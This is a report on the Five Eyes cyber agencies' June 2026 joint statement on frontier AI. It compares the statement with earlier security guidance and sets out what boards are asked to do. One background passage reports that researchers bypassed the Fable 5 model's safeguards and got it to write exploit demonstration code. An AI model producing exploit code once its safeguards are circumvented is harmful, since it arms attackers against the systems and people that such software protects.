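# What the Five Eyes cyber agencies asked organisations to do about frontier AI in June 2026

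## The statement of 22 June 2026 and why it was issued

On 22 June 2026, the leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) published a joint statement of about two and a half pages, *The AI shift in cyber risk: why leaders must act now*. Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The signatories warned that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time) is changing how attackers break into computer systems and how defenders protect them. They told boards and executives to treat this as their own responsibility rather than a matter for technical staff, and listed five practical actions for organisations.

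Six officials signed, because the United States has two agencies in the group.

| Country | Agency | Signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), part of the Australian Signals Directorate | Stephanie Crowe, head |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre), part of the Communications Security Establishment | Rajiv Gupta, head |
| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ), part of the Government Communications Security Bureau | Catriona Robinson, head |
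| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-UK), part of Government Communications Headquarters | Richard Horne, chief executive |
| United States | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Nick Andersen, acting director |
| United States | National Security Agency (NSA) | David Imbordino, director of its Cyber Security Directorate |

Four of these bodies are each part of an agency that also intercepts foreign communications. The NSA is itself such an agency, though Imbordino runs only its cyber security side. CISA is a civilian body.

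### Flaws, exploits and the time a defender has

The argument relies on a few technical terms, which an invented example can explain. A dental clinic takes bookings through a website that runs on bought-in software. Each patient's page has an address ending in a number, and the software never checks who is requesting the page, so anyone who changes the number can see another patient's records. That flaw is a vulnerability, meaning a fault in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. A short program that goes through every number and saves each page is an exploit, meaning code or a method that uses a vulnerability to gain access or cause damage. When the software's maker learns of the flaw, it writes a patch, which is an update that adds the missing check. The patch protects the clinic only after someone there installs it. Until the maker releases the patch, the flaw is called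 a zero-day.

Suppose the clinic installs updates on the first of every month and the patch comes out on the 2nd. If attackers need six weeks to find the flaw and write the exploit, the clinic installs the patch nearly two weeks before they can attack. If they need only two days, they can exploit the flaw for almost four weeks before the clinic installs the patch. If attackers find the flaw before the maker does, no patching schedule helps, and the clinic depends on other safeguards, such as limits on what the website can reach or a rehearsed plan for disconnecting it.

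Automated tools for finding bugs have existed for decades, but attackers still needed a long time to turn a bug into a working exploit, as Help Net Security noted in *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days*. That step became much faster in the spring of 2026.

### From Mythos Preview to the June export controls

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that can outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg,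 in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine. The maintainers had patched all three by the time of the announcement.

Anthropic held the model back from general release. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable models. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was worried less by the model's discovery of complex flaws in internal tests than by its ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an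 exploit and combine them into an attack that worked from start to finish.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later the US government placed both under export controls. The order required Anthropic to suspend access to them for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It did not cover the company's other models. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

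The order did not require Anthropic to cut off American users, but *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The same post traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected to the order, and found that weaker models already on the market could identify the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. The government allowed a set of US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had confirmed the change.

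The six officials published their statement ten days into the shutdown and eight days before the government lifted the controls. As written, the order barred the staff of four of the six agencies from the models. *Five Eyes alliance warns of potential AI-powered cyber threat "crises"* (Riehl, 2026) reports that Canada's Cyber Centre had gained access to Mythos only that month, before the suspension.

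How far these events prompted the statement has to be inferred, because the signatories named no company, model or government order. Reuters, in *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns* (2026), took it as a further sign of officials' concern about Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. New Zealand's announcement, NCSC-NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), partly supports that reading. It tied the appeal to the speed and scale at which frontier AI can find and exploit vulnerabilities, and in it Robinson told organisations to prepare for a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents. She added that NCSC-NZ was using frontier models and working with their providers. Neither document mentions the export controls, and the advances since April explain the timing well enough without them.

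### What the text asks for

The signatories began by asking leaders to assess their organisation's risk, its readiness and who is accountable; put basic security practices first; give the people in charge of cyber security the authority and resources they need; and stay engaged as threats and guidance change. Their reasons were that AI lowers the barriers for malicious actors and keeps shortening the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and its exploitation. They concluded that boards and executives should satisfy themselves that security controls will work during a real incident, not just that they exist. Doing so means "reassessing long-standing trade-offs". The signatories did not specify which, though postponing updates to avoid downtime is an obvious candidate.

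The statement sets out three "core principles". The first is that security by design and by default must become standard practice, so that makers build security into products and ship them with safe settings instead of leaving this to customers. The second is defence in depth, or several independent layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. The third is a forecast that previously unknown vulnerabilities, including zero-days, will emerge as AI systems evolve. The wording leaves it unclear whether the signatories meant flaws inside AI systems or flaws in other software that AI will bring to light. The rest of the text is mostly about the second kind. The agencies then warn that "breaches will occur" and advise that preparation keeps a breach from growing into an operational and financial crisis.

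The five practical actions are the core of the statement. The signatories acknowledged that the actions "are not new, but are now urgent", and the agencies had given most of this advice before.

1. Reduce the attack surface, which is the sum of all the points at which an outsider could try to enter an organisation's systems. Leaders should question whether a system needs to be reachable from outside at all, and isolate it if the answer is no.
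2. Speed up patching, above all on operational systems, where updates tend to come round slowly.
3. Address legacy systems, the ones still in use that their makers no longer support or that cannot meet current security requirements. The signatories called them "strategic liabilities".
4. Strengthen access controls by limiting who can reach critical systems, enforcing strong authentication (proof that users are who they claim to be) and reviewing permissions regularly.
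5. Prepare for incidents. Organisations should test their response plans and train their staff on the assumption that an attacker will get in, and aim for quick containment and recovery.

The signatories also urged organisations to use AI for defence, writing that adversaries already use it to move faster and defenders must do the same. They named four uses: detecting vulnerabilities earlier, improving software quality, watching for unusual behaviour and responding faster to incidents. They warned against simply collecting tools and wrote, in almost the same words as in the opening passage, that success comes from getting the basics right, acting quickly and building security into business strategy.

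The statement closes with an appeal to leaders across industry, "including vendors", to act now and work together. Apart from that phrase and the first core principle, it contains almost nothing for the companies that make software. This is a little odd, because the clinic in the example depends on its software vendor for a patch.

### What "months" refers to

News coverage focused on the line "The timeline is not years, it is months." In the sentence before it, the signatories said they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's current expectations and to transform both offensive and defensive capabilities. The timeline refers to that transformation.

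The word "months" appears again near the end, where the signatories wrote that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". This time it refers to how long an organisation's picture of its own risk stays accurate. A clinic manager who chose monthly updates in January, believing that exploits take six weeks, could be wrong by the summer. The Australian Signals Directorate used only this second claim in its summary, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026).

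Neither sentence puts AI-assisted attacks in the future, and the signatories wrote in the present tense about adversaries who use AI. Several outlets nonetheless reported that the first attacks were approaching. Computer Weekly's headline was *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), and Euronews ran *AI cyber threat 'months, not years' away, intelligence agencies warn* (2026). Gizmodo went further and announced that catastrophes were imminent. In *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are 'months' away*, published by The Next Web, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that the agencies expected models capable of serious harm to be "months away" from public availability. The statement does not contain that phrase or forecast release dates. iTnews, in *"Must act now" to counter AI-borne cyber attacks, 'Five Eyes' says*, took the months to be the time left to act,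 which is a fair inference. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026), came closer to the statement, warning that the best models could outpace prevailing security know-how within months.

The signatories contributed to this confusion. They did not say how many months they meant or what would count as a transformation, and they offered no data, so it is hard to judge from later events whether the prediction was right.

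Some reports also misidentified who issued the warning. Euronews and Computer Weekly credited intelligence agencies, Stanciuc credited "five intelligence services", and the headline in The Straits Times used the phrase "spy alliance". Gizmodo reported that the intelligence chiefs of all five countries had signed. The signatories were the officials responsible for cyber security and the acting head of CISA, not the chiefs of the parent intelligence agencies. This affects how much readers should infer from the statement, because an intelligence assessment might draw on secret knowledge of what particular adversaries are planning. The June statement gives advice from cyber defenders, and it names no adversary and describes no operation.

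### Its standing

The statement is advice and has no legal force. It uses the verbs "urge" and "call on", and New Zealand's agency described it as a call to action. The NSA posted it as a news item, and CISA put it on its blog as *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). The signatories addressed leaders without restricting the advice by country, industry or size of organisation, so the same five actions apply to a bank in Toronto and to the invented dental clinic.

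The agencies set no deadlines, measures of success or penalties. They asked organisations to patch faster but did not say within how many days, so a company that cut its patching time from ninety days to eighty could claim to have followed the advice as truthfully as one that cut it to two. They also asked for strong authentication without specifying which methods qualify. Reuters called the text "light on details" and found that it mostly restated core security advice. The agencies warned only that organisations that delay face "growing and avoidable risk". ASD's summary does list regulatory penalties among the possible consequences of a breach, but these would have to come from laws and regulators that already apply to the organisation.

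## What the same agencies had advised before

The Five Eyes cyber security agencies acknowledged in their June 2026 statement that the five actions they recommended "are not new". Most of the agencies had kept lists of basic security measures for years, and several also published notices about frontier AI between April and June 2026. Nearly all of the statement's recommendations appear in those lists or notices, though the statement omits several of the older measures.

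### The standing lists

The oldest list, Britain's *10 Steps to Cyber Security*, dates from 2012, and NCSC-UK revised it on 11 May 2021 to take account of cloud services, home working and ransomware (malicious software that locks an organisation's data until it pays), according to Slaughter and May's *Free cyber alert service and new guidance launched by NCSC*. The law firm added that most of the FTSE 350, a group of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, used the guidance. NCSC-UK's *10 Steps to Cyber Security* (2021) covers risk management, engagement and training, asset management, architecture and configuration, vulnerability management, identity and access management, data security, logging and monitoring, incident management, and supply chain security. The agency wrote it for security professionals and technical staff in medium to large organisations. Directors had a separate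 Cyber Security Board Toolkit to use alongside it, according to WiredGov's *Large UK organisations offered ten steps to stay ahead of cyber threat*. The British government also backs Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme that covers the most common attacks and is open to small firms.

Australia's list is shorter and more technical. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight explained* (2017), the agency picked what it considered the most effective measures from a longer catalogue:

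- patch applications
- patch operating systems
- use multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity on top of a password
- restrict administrative privileges, the powers to change a whole system
- allow only approved programs to run
- restrict macros, the small programs that can hide inside Microsoft Office documents
- harden everyday software by switching off risky features
- make regular backups.

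An auditor can check each of these on a computer, which is hard to do with a heading like "risk management". ASD designed the eight for internet-connected IT networks and warned that other strategies may better suit operational technology (the equipment that controls things like pumps and power lines). The June signatories singled out "operational systems with long update cycles", which goes beyond that scope if they meant such equipment.

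Canada had a top ten by October 2017, when the Cyber Centre's parent agency issued CSE's *Protecting GC Networks and Information with the Top 10* (2017). It was a sheet for federal departments, and it belonged to an "Executive Series", so at least one of the agencies was already explaining these measures to executives almost nine years before the June statement. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Top 10 IT security actions* are:

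1. Bring internet traffic through fewer gateways, and monitor and defend them.
2. Patch operating systems and applications.
3. Control who holds administrative privileges.
4. Harden the same software against attack.
5. Keep information in separate segments.
6. Train staff in ways that suit their work.
7. Protect information across the whole organisation.
8. Protect individual machines.
9. Isolate web-facing applications.
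10. Allow only listed applications to run.

The NSA (2018) published its own list of ten measures for large organisations in March 2018, ranked by how well they worked against skilled, persistent intruders. Immediate software updates came first, followed by control of privileged accounts, rules that let only digitally signed software run, and a rehearsed recovery plan with backups. The remaining six were an inventory of systems, a constant hunt for intruders, modern hardware, segmentation (dividing a network so that a break-in in one part does not open the rest), services that flag suspicious files and addresses, and multi-factor authentication. The NSA put updates first because attackers study each patch to find the flaw it repairs and often have an exploit soon afterwards, which they can use against organisations that are slow to update. It also told organisations to assume that an intruder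 was already inside.

The five countries had also issued technical advice together. *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (cybersecurity authorities of five nations, 2020), dated 1 September, carries the logos of all the agencies behind the June statement, or their parents, except the NSA. ASD posted it for large organisations, infrastructure operators and government. Much of it is guidance for people investigating a break-in, including warnings about natural reactions that backfire. For instance, resetting passwords or blocking the attacker's addresses too early can alert an intruder who has other ways in. The advisory also has a long section on preparation, in which the agencies recommended patching outward-facing systems at once, fully switching off retired servers, and giving each account only the access it needs. They also recommended keeping offline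 backups at another site and storing logs of critical systems in one place for at least a year.

### The notices of spring 2026

On 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice for businesses of all sizes and for government, with the announcement as its main example. It recommended reducing the attack surface, patching every day, using AI to find vulnerabilities, and building layered security. The patching advice was much more demanding than anything in the June statement. The agency wanted organisations to accept less testing before installing patches, and to consider installing every patch whatever its severity rating, because attackers can chain minor flaws into a serious attack. It also told organisations to ask their vendors how the vendors use AI to find and fix flaws.

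Six days later two British ministers wrote to business leaders. In *AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) said the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months instead of every eight, according to an estimate by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests such models. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at their next board meeting if they had not done so recently, rehearse their response to an attack, obtain Cyber Essentials certification and sign up for NCSC-UK's free warning service. Like the June signatories, they acknowledged that the steps were not new, describing them as "the same cyber hygiene measures recommended for traditional cyber threats".

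New Zealand followed on 23 April, again citing Mythos. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) gave senior leaders eleven questions to ask their security team, including how the organisation would cope if it had to patch more often and what it had learned from its last incident rehearsal. A separate part gave network defenders a list of tasks, such as removing unused applications, disabling unused accounts and segmenting the network.

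By 30 April some evidence was available, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued an update. AISI had found that Mythos could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in some runs, although the test networks had no active defenders. A single release of Mozilla's Firefox browser had fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Mythos. Researchers had also reproduced many of the model's techniques for finding flaws with cheap models that anyone can download, and ASD concluded that it was no longer safe to assume attackers would lag many months behind. Its six recommendations were to check core controls, minimise the attack surface, patch promptly, build layered defences that assume a breach, rehearse incident response and use AI for defence. These are close to the recommendations in the June statement, but they don't include separate entries for legacy systems and access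 controls.

That spring, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published *Frontier artificial intelligence*, a notice for organisations in every sector, with an extra passage for critical infrastructure. It was more pessimistic than the other notices. The Cyber Centre told readers to assume that AI-driven attacks may get past preventive controls and outpace vendors' fixes, and warned infrastructure operators to prepare for long periods cut off from outside networks. Its recommendations included daily checks for patches, phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication for all accounts, and tight segmentation around an organisation's most valuable systems.

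NCSC-UK gave its advice in several blog posts and remarks by its officials. It had been assessing AI's effect on the cyber threat since January 2024, and in a later assessment covering the period to 2027 it warned that "Technical surprise is likely." The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced a joint post with NCSC-UK on how defenders could use AI, for example to harden their systems. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reported that on 1 May NCSC-UK's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, urged all organisations to prepare for a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers old flaws. Richard Horne, who would sign the June statement, had made its main points on his own. According to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*, he told organisations to follow established guidance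 on exposure, updates and monitoring, and called cyber risk a business risk that boards must take up.

The closest forerunner of the June list came from outside the cyber agencies, in an advisory to federal bodies from Australia's Department of Home Affairs. In it, the Australian Government predicted a "vulnerability storm". On 4 June NCSC New Zealand published its own version for government agencies, *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026), and credited the Australian text. The accompanying action sheet, *Frontier AI*, sets out six strategies in order: reduce the attack surface, fix vulnerabilities, replace legacy technology, prepare for incidents, adopt AI for defence, and modernise. The June statement has the first five in the same order, with access controls added after legacy systems. The order is a natural one, so the match may be a coincidence, but the Australian advisory seems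 a plausible source. The action sheet also seems to have been written in haste, since its description of the "Prepare" strategy repeats the one for "Secure" word for word and has nothing to do with incidents.

NCSC New Zealand published one more notice, *Frontier AI* (2026), on 18 June, four days before the statement. It advised network defenders to assume that attackers will compromise their organisation, and to find out which systems can be reached from the internet and which third-party components their software contains.

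### The lists side by side

The table compares these documents with the June statement's five practical actions and its two other main demands, on leadership and on AI for defence. "More specific" means the earlier document gave more detail than the June statement on what to do, how to do it or how soon. "In part" means it covered only part of the action or mentioned it briefly. The entries for the Essential Eight, the Canadian Top 10 and the 10 Steps are based on the headings and short summaries, and the manuals behind those lists contain more.

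| Document | Attack surface | Patching | Legacy systems | Access controls | Incidents | Leadership | AI for defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate, Essential Eight, 2017 | In part | Present | Absent | More specific | In part | Absent | Absent |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Top 10 | More specific | Present | Absent | In part | In part | Absent | Absent |
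| NSA, top ten, 2018 | More specific | More specific | Present | More specific | More specific | Absent | Absent |
| Cybersecurity authorities of five nations, September 2020 | More specific | More specific | More specific | More specific | More specific | Absent | Absent |
| NCSC-UK, 10 Steps, 2021 | In part | Present | Absent | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Australian Signals Directorate, 9 April 2026 | More specific | More specific | Present | In part | In part | Absent | Present |
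| NCSC New Zealand, 23 April 2026 | More specific | Present | Absent | Present | Present | More specific | Present |
| Australian Signals Directorate, 30 April 2026 | Present | Present | Absent | Absent | Present | In part | Present |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, frontier AI notice, spring 2026 | More specific | More specific | Present | More specific | In part | Absent | Present |
| NCSC New Zealand, advisory and action sheet, June 2026 | More specific | More specific | More specific | Present | Present | Present | Present |

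Every row includes patching and, at least in part, attack surface. Of the five actions, legacy systems had received the least attention, and half of the documents have no entry for them. The agencies may have treated them as part of patching, since an unsupported system no longer receives patches. ASD and the Cyber Centre both covered them under patching in their spring notices.

The demands on leadership and AI are the real additions to the standing lists, and the spring notices had already introduced both. New Zealand's guidance of early June covers all seven columns. So by 22 June the signatories had no new subjects to raise, and on most subjects at least one of their own agencies had already given more detail.

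### What the signatories left out

The June statement omits or barely mentions four measures that recur in the earlier documents. The invented dental clinic shows what each one does.

Central logging means collecting records of activity from every system in one place. If someone runs a program that requests each patient's page in turn, the web server records thousands of requests from a single source, and a person or an alarm can detect them. Without those records, the clinic may never learn which files the attacker took. Logging is one of the 10 Steps, and the 2020 advisory gives many instructions on it. The June statement mentions watching for unusual behaviour only as something AI tools can do.

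The clinic also needs backups, because an attacker who encrypts its appointment book can demand money for the key. The clinic can refuse if it has a recent copy stored where the attacker cannot reach it. The Essential Eight includes backups, and the NSA ranked a recovery plan with offsite copies fourth out of ten. The June signatories asked for fast recovery but did not mention backups.

Segmentation would keep an intruder on the booking website from reaching the X-ray archive. The signatories came close to recommending it when they advised isolating systems that do not need outside exposure and called for defence in depth, but they never named it or explained that networks also need internal barriers. The omission is unfortunate because segmentation is one of the few measures with some direct evidence behind it. In its 30 April update, the Australian Signals Directorate reported that in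 AISI's tests Mythos frequently got stuck and needed further human prompting where the network was segmented or more complex, especially at the boundary between office IT and operational technology. Stronger models have appeared since, and the result may not hold for them.

The clinic's manager could ask the company that makes its booking software how quickly it fixes flaws and whether it uses AI to look for them. Supply chain security was added to the 10 Steps in 2021. ASD and NCSC-NZ both recommended such questions in April 2026, but the June signatories didn't give customers any.

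Brevity explains some of this, since the signatories were writing for boards and few directors configure log servers. That reason doesn't apply to suppliers, because executives routinely choose them and sign their contracts.

Canada filled most of the gaps within two days. On 24 June the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) issued what it presented as a follow-up to the joint statement. It repeated the advice on patching, exposure, legacy systems and incident plans, and added central logs, segmentation and phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which prevents a fake website from capturing and reusing a login. It also told organisations to make sure their outside service providers apply strong security measures. Other additions concerned organisations' own use of AI, such as clear rules on what information staff may give to AI tools. The Cyber Centre still did not mention backups,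 though it did tell organisations to plan for recovery.

### Was old advice worth repeating?

The trade site Piracy Monitor's *"Five Eyes" security agencies want closer scrutiny to AI* described the statement in its headline as "echoing pre-AI cyber concerns". This is a serious objection, because an organisation that adopted the Essential Eight in 2017 learned little from the June statement, and one that had ignored them for nine years got a vaguer version of the same advice. New Zealand's action sheet shows how little of the guidance was new. NCSC-NZ compared the sheet's fifteen actions with the controls in the country's existing information security manual and found matches for eleven. Three of the remaining four are uses of AI, and the fourth is detecting when a system's settings drift from the approved ones.

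*AI is shrinking the cyber defence window* (Sharp, 2026), an article for New Zealand's Institute of Directors published three days after the statement, called the statement highly unusual for its urgency, its call to action and its sign-off by the heads of the agencies. On this view, the statement's content matters less than who issued it, whom it addresses and how soon the agencies want action. Patrick Sharp runs the New Zealand security firm Aura Information Security, which benefits when directors worry about security, but the argument is still worth considering.

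The June 2026 advice differs most clearly from earlier advice in its signatures. Six named officials from five countries signed it, whereas the 2020 advisory carried logos but no names, and most of the spring notices were unsigned web pages. Named officials are harder for a chief executive to dismiss. British companies, however, had already received a letter from two ministers in April.

The change of audience is smaller than it looks. The standing lists were mostly for technical staff, who can install a patch but usually cannot decide, as a board can, to shut down a production line to do it. But the Canadian sheet of 2017, the British board toolkit, the ministers' letter and New Zealand's eleven questions were already written for leaders. The June statement added one short text for leaders in all five countries.

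The NSA was already telling organisations to update "immediately" in 2018, but the reason for hurrying is new. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security wrote on 24 June that frontier models can sometimes leave defenders only hours to react, where they used to have days or weeks. If that is right, the 2018 advice has become more important. The June signatories also made this argument but gave no figures, so a sceptical director had to take it on trust or look for the numbers elsewhere.

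Whether repeating the advice helps depends largely on why organisations had not acted on it before. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* described the measures in the Australian advisory as "long-neglected", and lack of awareness is rarely the reason for such long neglect. If the obstacle was money, or managers who would not accept downtime, it is sensible to address the people who control both. Having more senior officials sign the message does little about a shortage of skilled staff or machinery that nobody can safely update.

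Another criticism is that the old measures may no longer be enough, even if organisations adopt them promptly. Cyber Daily's *AI is 'rapidly transforming' cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* (2026) reported one expert's warning that this is a problem "we cannot patch our way out of". The Cyber Centre had accepted part of this criticism in the spring, when it warned that attacks may come faster than vendors can release fixes. But patching was always just one item on these lists, and the measures that limit damage after a break-in do not depend on a fix being ready. The agencies have continued to recommend the older measures. On 3 September 2026 the NSA (2026) released a guide to basic security against AI-assisted attackers that builds on its 2018 top ten. The guide lists multi-factor authentication, which ranked tenth in 2018, among the immediate steps, and segmentation and continuous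 monitoring as longer-term goals.

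## Making boards and executives responsible

The agencies addressed their June statement to boards and executives, and called cyber risk a "core business risk and leadership responsibility". This matters in practice because a technical team cannot decide how much risk the organisation should run, how much it should spend to reduce that risk, or who is accountable for the risk that remains.

The UK Government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* (2025) describes this division of labour. Directors define the organisation's risk appetite, which is how much risk it is prepared to take to meet its objectives. They agree who owns cyber risk, both among the executives and among the non-executive directors who oversee them. They also check that resources go to the risks they have agreed to manage. Managers choose and run the controls, which are safeguards such as backups, login checks and alarms.

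If a security chief asks for money to replace an old server and the finance director refuses, then under this scheme the leadership has accepted the risk of keeping it, and the security chief should not have to answer for that choice after a breach. Unless someone records the refusal as a decision about risk, the organisation runs the risk without anyone having agreed to it.

### A trade-off in numbers

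Delaying updates to avoid an outage can go wrong, and it is probably one of the "long-standing trade-offs" that the signatories wanted leaders to reassess.

Suppose the dental clinic belongs to a chain of forty that share one booking system. Each update takes the system down for a morning and costs £20,000 in missed appointments, so the chain updates four times a year. Monthly updates would add eight interruptions and £160,000 in losses a year. A break-in would cost about £2 million. Since £160,000 is 8% of £2 million, monthly updates would save money only if they cut the yearly chance of a break-in by more than 8 percentage points.

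When attackers needed six weeks to write an exploit, the security team put that chance at 6% with quarterly updates and 2% with monthly ones. The 4-point difference was worth £80,000 a year, so the chain was right to wait. Once attackers need only two days, the team puts the chances at 20% and 8%. The 12-point difference is worth £240,000 a year, so waiting now costs more than updating monthly, although nothing inside the company has changed.

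The technician who runs the booking system can't make this choice for the clinics, which lose the appointments, but the board can. The board could also pay for a second copy of the system, so that staff can update one copy while patients use the other, which would remove most of the conflict. If it chooses monthly updates, an 8% chance of a £2 million loss remains, and the directors have to accept that risk, insure against it or pay to reduce it.

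Real companies don't know these probabilities precisely, and updates carry their own risks. In *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin for the institutions it supervises, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) warned that frequent patching can increase the risk of outages and instability. It suggested simpler procedures for testing and approving changes, and tighter barriers inside the network where an immediate patch isn't feasible. A board that orders faster patching without paying for either may get more outages caused by the updates themselves.

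### Evidence that a control works

Even if the dental chain copies its patient records every night, its directors cannot know whether the copies are complete or how long the clinics would have to close until someone has restored the copies onto clean machines. The June signatories asked leaders to be confident about this.

They did not say where the confidence should come from. The UK Government had been a little more helpful, telling directors to "gain assurance" of something in 16 of the Code's 22 actions. The Code's glossary defines assurance as confidence or verification that controls are effective, often through audits, reviews or outside checks. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates financial firms and markets, went further in its *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026), sent on 8 May to firms with a financial services licence.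 ASIC warned boards against relying only on "assurances", by which it seems to have meant managers' word that all is well, and wanted test results, audit findings, lessons from incidents and independent validation.

ASIC also asked for reports on whether controls work from end to end, not just on activity. A report that the dental chain's staff installed 900 patches last month describes activity. The directors would learn more from a list of the serious flaws still open, showing how long each has been open and whether an outside tester managed to exploit it.

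In June and July 2026, ASIC and the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, held nine roundtables with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. Their later report, *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), lists questions that participants thought boards and executives should ask, matched with evidence. The table condenses the list.

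| Question for the board | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Have we already decided who can shut systems down, what to restore first and what to tell the public? | Clear decision-making authority, tested routes for escalating a problem, and signs that frontier AI has changed risk appetite or investment |
| Can we find and fix critical vulnerabilities quickly enough? | Records of fixes made within acceptable times, tested backups and recovery, strong identity controls, effective monitoring |
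| Which suppliers support our critical operations, and what happens if a common one fails? | Maps of dependencies, tested fallback arrangements, clear accountability between the organisation and its suppliers |
| Are we working with the rest of the industry on shared risks? | Participation in information-sharing forums and joint exercises |

The regulators added that if the board would debate key decisions for the first time during an incident, it should treat this as a priority gap. At the dental chain, someone needs to know in advance whether the head of IT may take the booking system offline at 3 a.m. without calling the chief executive.

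Directors also have to understand the evidence they get. In late 2025, APRA examined how a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds were adopting AI. In a letter to industry, APRA (2026) reported that many boards were still developing the technical knowledge to challenge management on AI risks, and relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries. The finding concerned the firms' own use of AI, not their defences against attackers, but a board that relies too much on vendors to understand its AI probably does the same with its defences. Internal auditors often lacked specialist AI skills as well.

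### Earlier appeals to leaders

CISA made a similar appeal to American executives in February 2022, when it launched its Shields Up campaign as Russia prepared to invade Ukraine. It asked chief executives to include their chief information security officer in decisions about company risk, to lower the threshold at which staff report suspected incidents to senior management and the government, and to take part in rehearsing the response plan. It also asked them to make sure that critical functions could continue after an intrusion, and to plan for the worst. The June 2026 request to empower cyber leaders "with authority and resources" is a shorter version of the 2022 request to include security officers in risk decisions.

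Britain's Governance Code, published on 8 April 2025, is a permanent standard, unlike Shields Up, which responded to a crisis. Of the earlier documents, it is the most specific about timing. Under the Code, directors should require formal reports on cyber security at least quarterly, with agreed measures and a tolerance for each, and make sure the organisation rehearses its incident plan at least once a year. They should also take training. The UK Government designed the Code for medium and large organisations, public and private, and did not write these expectations into company law.

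A year later, in their open letter of 15 April 2026, Kendall and Jarvis urged boards to use the Code and told them that cyber security is not something "to delegate to your IT team and forget about". They asked for a discussion at the next board meeting, which is about the closest any of these appeals comes to setting a deadline. The ministers also pointed out that small organisations with a Cyber Essentials certificate can get free cyber insurance. The letter had some official follow-up. *Cyber security implications of frontier AI*, a letter from the communications regulator Ofcom to operators of essential services, drew their attention to the ministers' letter. In May, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) reported that the government was inviting firms to take a Cyber Resilience Pledge.

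NCSC New Zealand was gentler than the ministers had been eight days earlier. It suggested that senior leaders "consider having a conversation" with their security team and seek regular reports on how it finds and manages vulnerabilities. Its eleven questions are a good place to start, particularly the last, on how better resourcing could improve security, because the team can use it to say what it has lacked. Two of the questions, on fixing flaws in software developed in-house, are nearly identical.

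The June statement is stronger in tone than these documents but weaker in content. It is firmer than New Zealand's agency in saying that controls must work under pressure, but it gives leaders no reporting interval, no questions and no role in a rehearsal. An executive who wanted to act on it would have done well to read the British Code next.

### The Australian board guidance of August 2026

Six weeks after the statement, the Australian Signals Directorate, one of the signatories' agencies, supplied some of the missing detail in joint guidance for boards. It wrote the guidance with the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), Australia's main body for directors. AICD (2026) announced the guidance on 3 August, and the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) posted it two days later.

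The guidance sets four main questions for directors to discuss with management, each with three more beneath it:

- How vulnerable is the organisation to AI-enabled attacks?
- Where could minor weaknesses, its own or its suppliers', combine into a major incident?
- Does it have control over its cyber security fundamentals?
- Can it keep operating during a serious incident?

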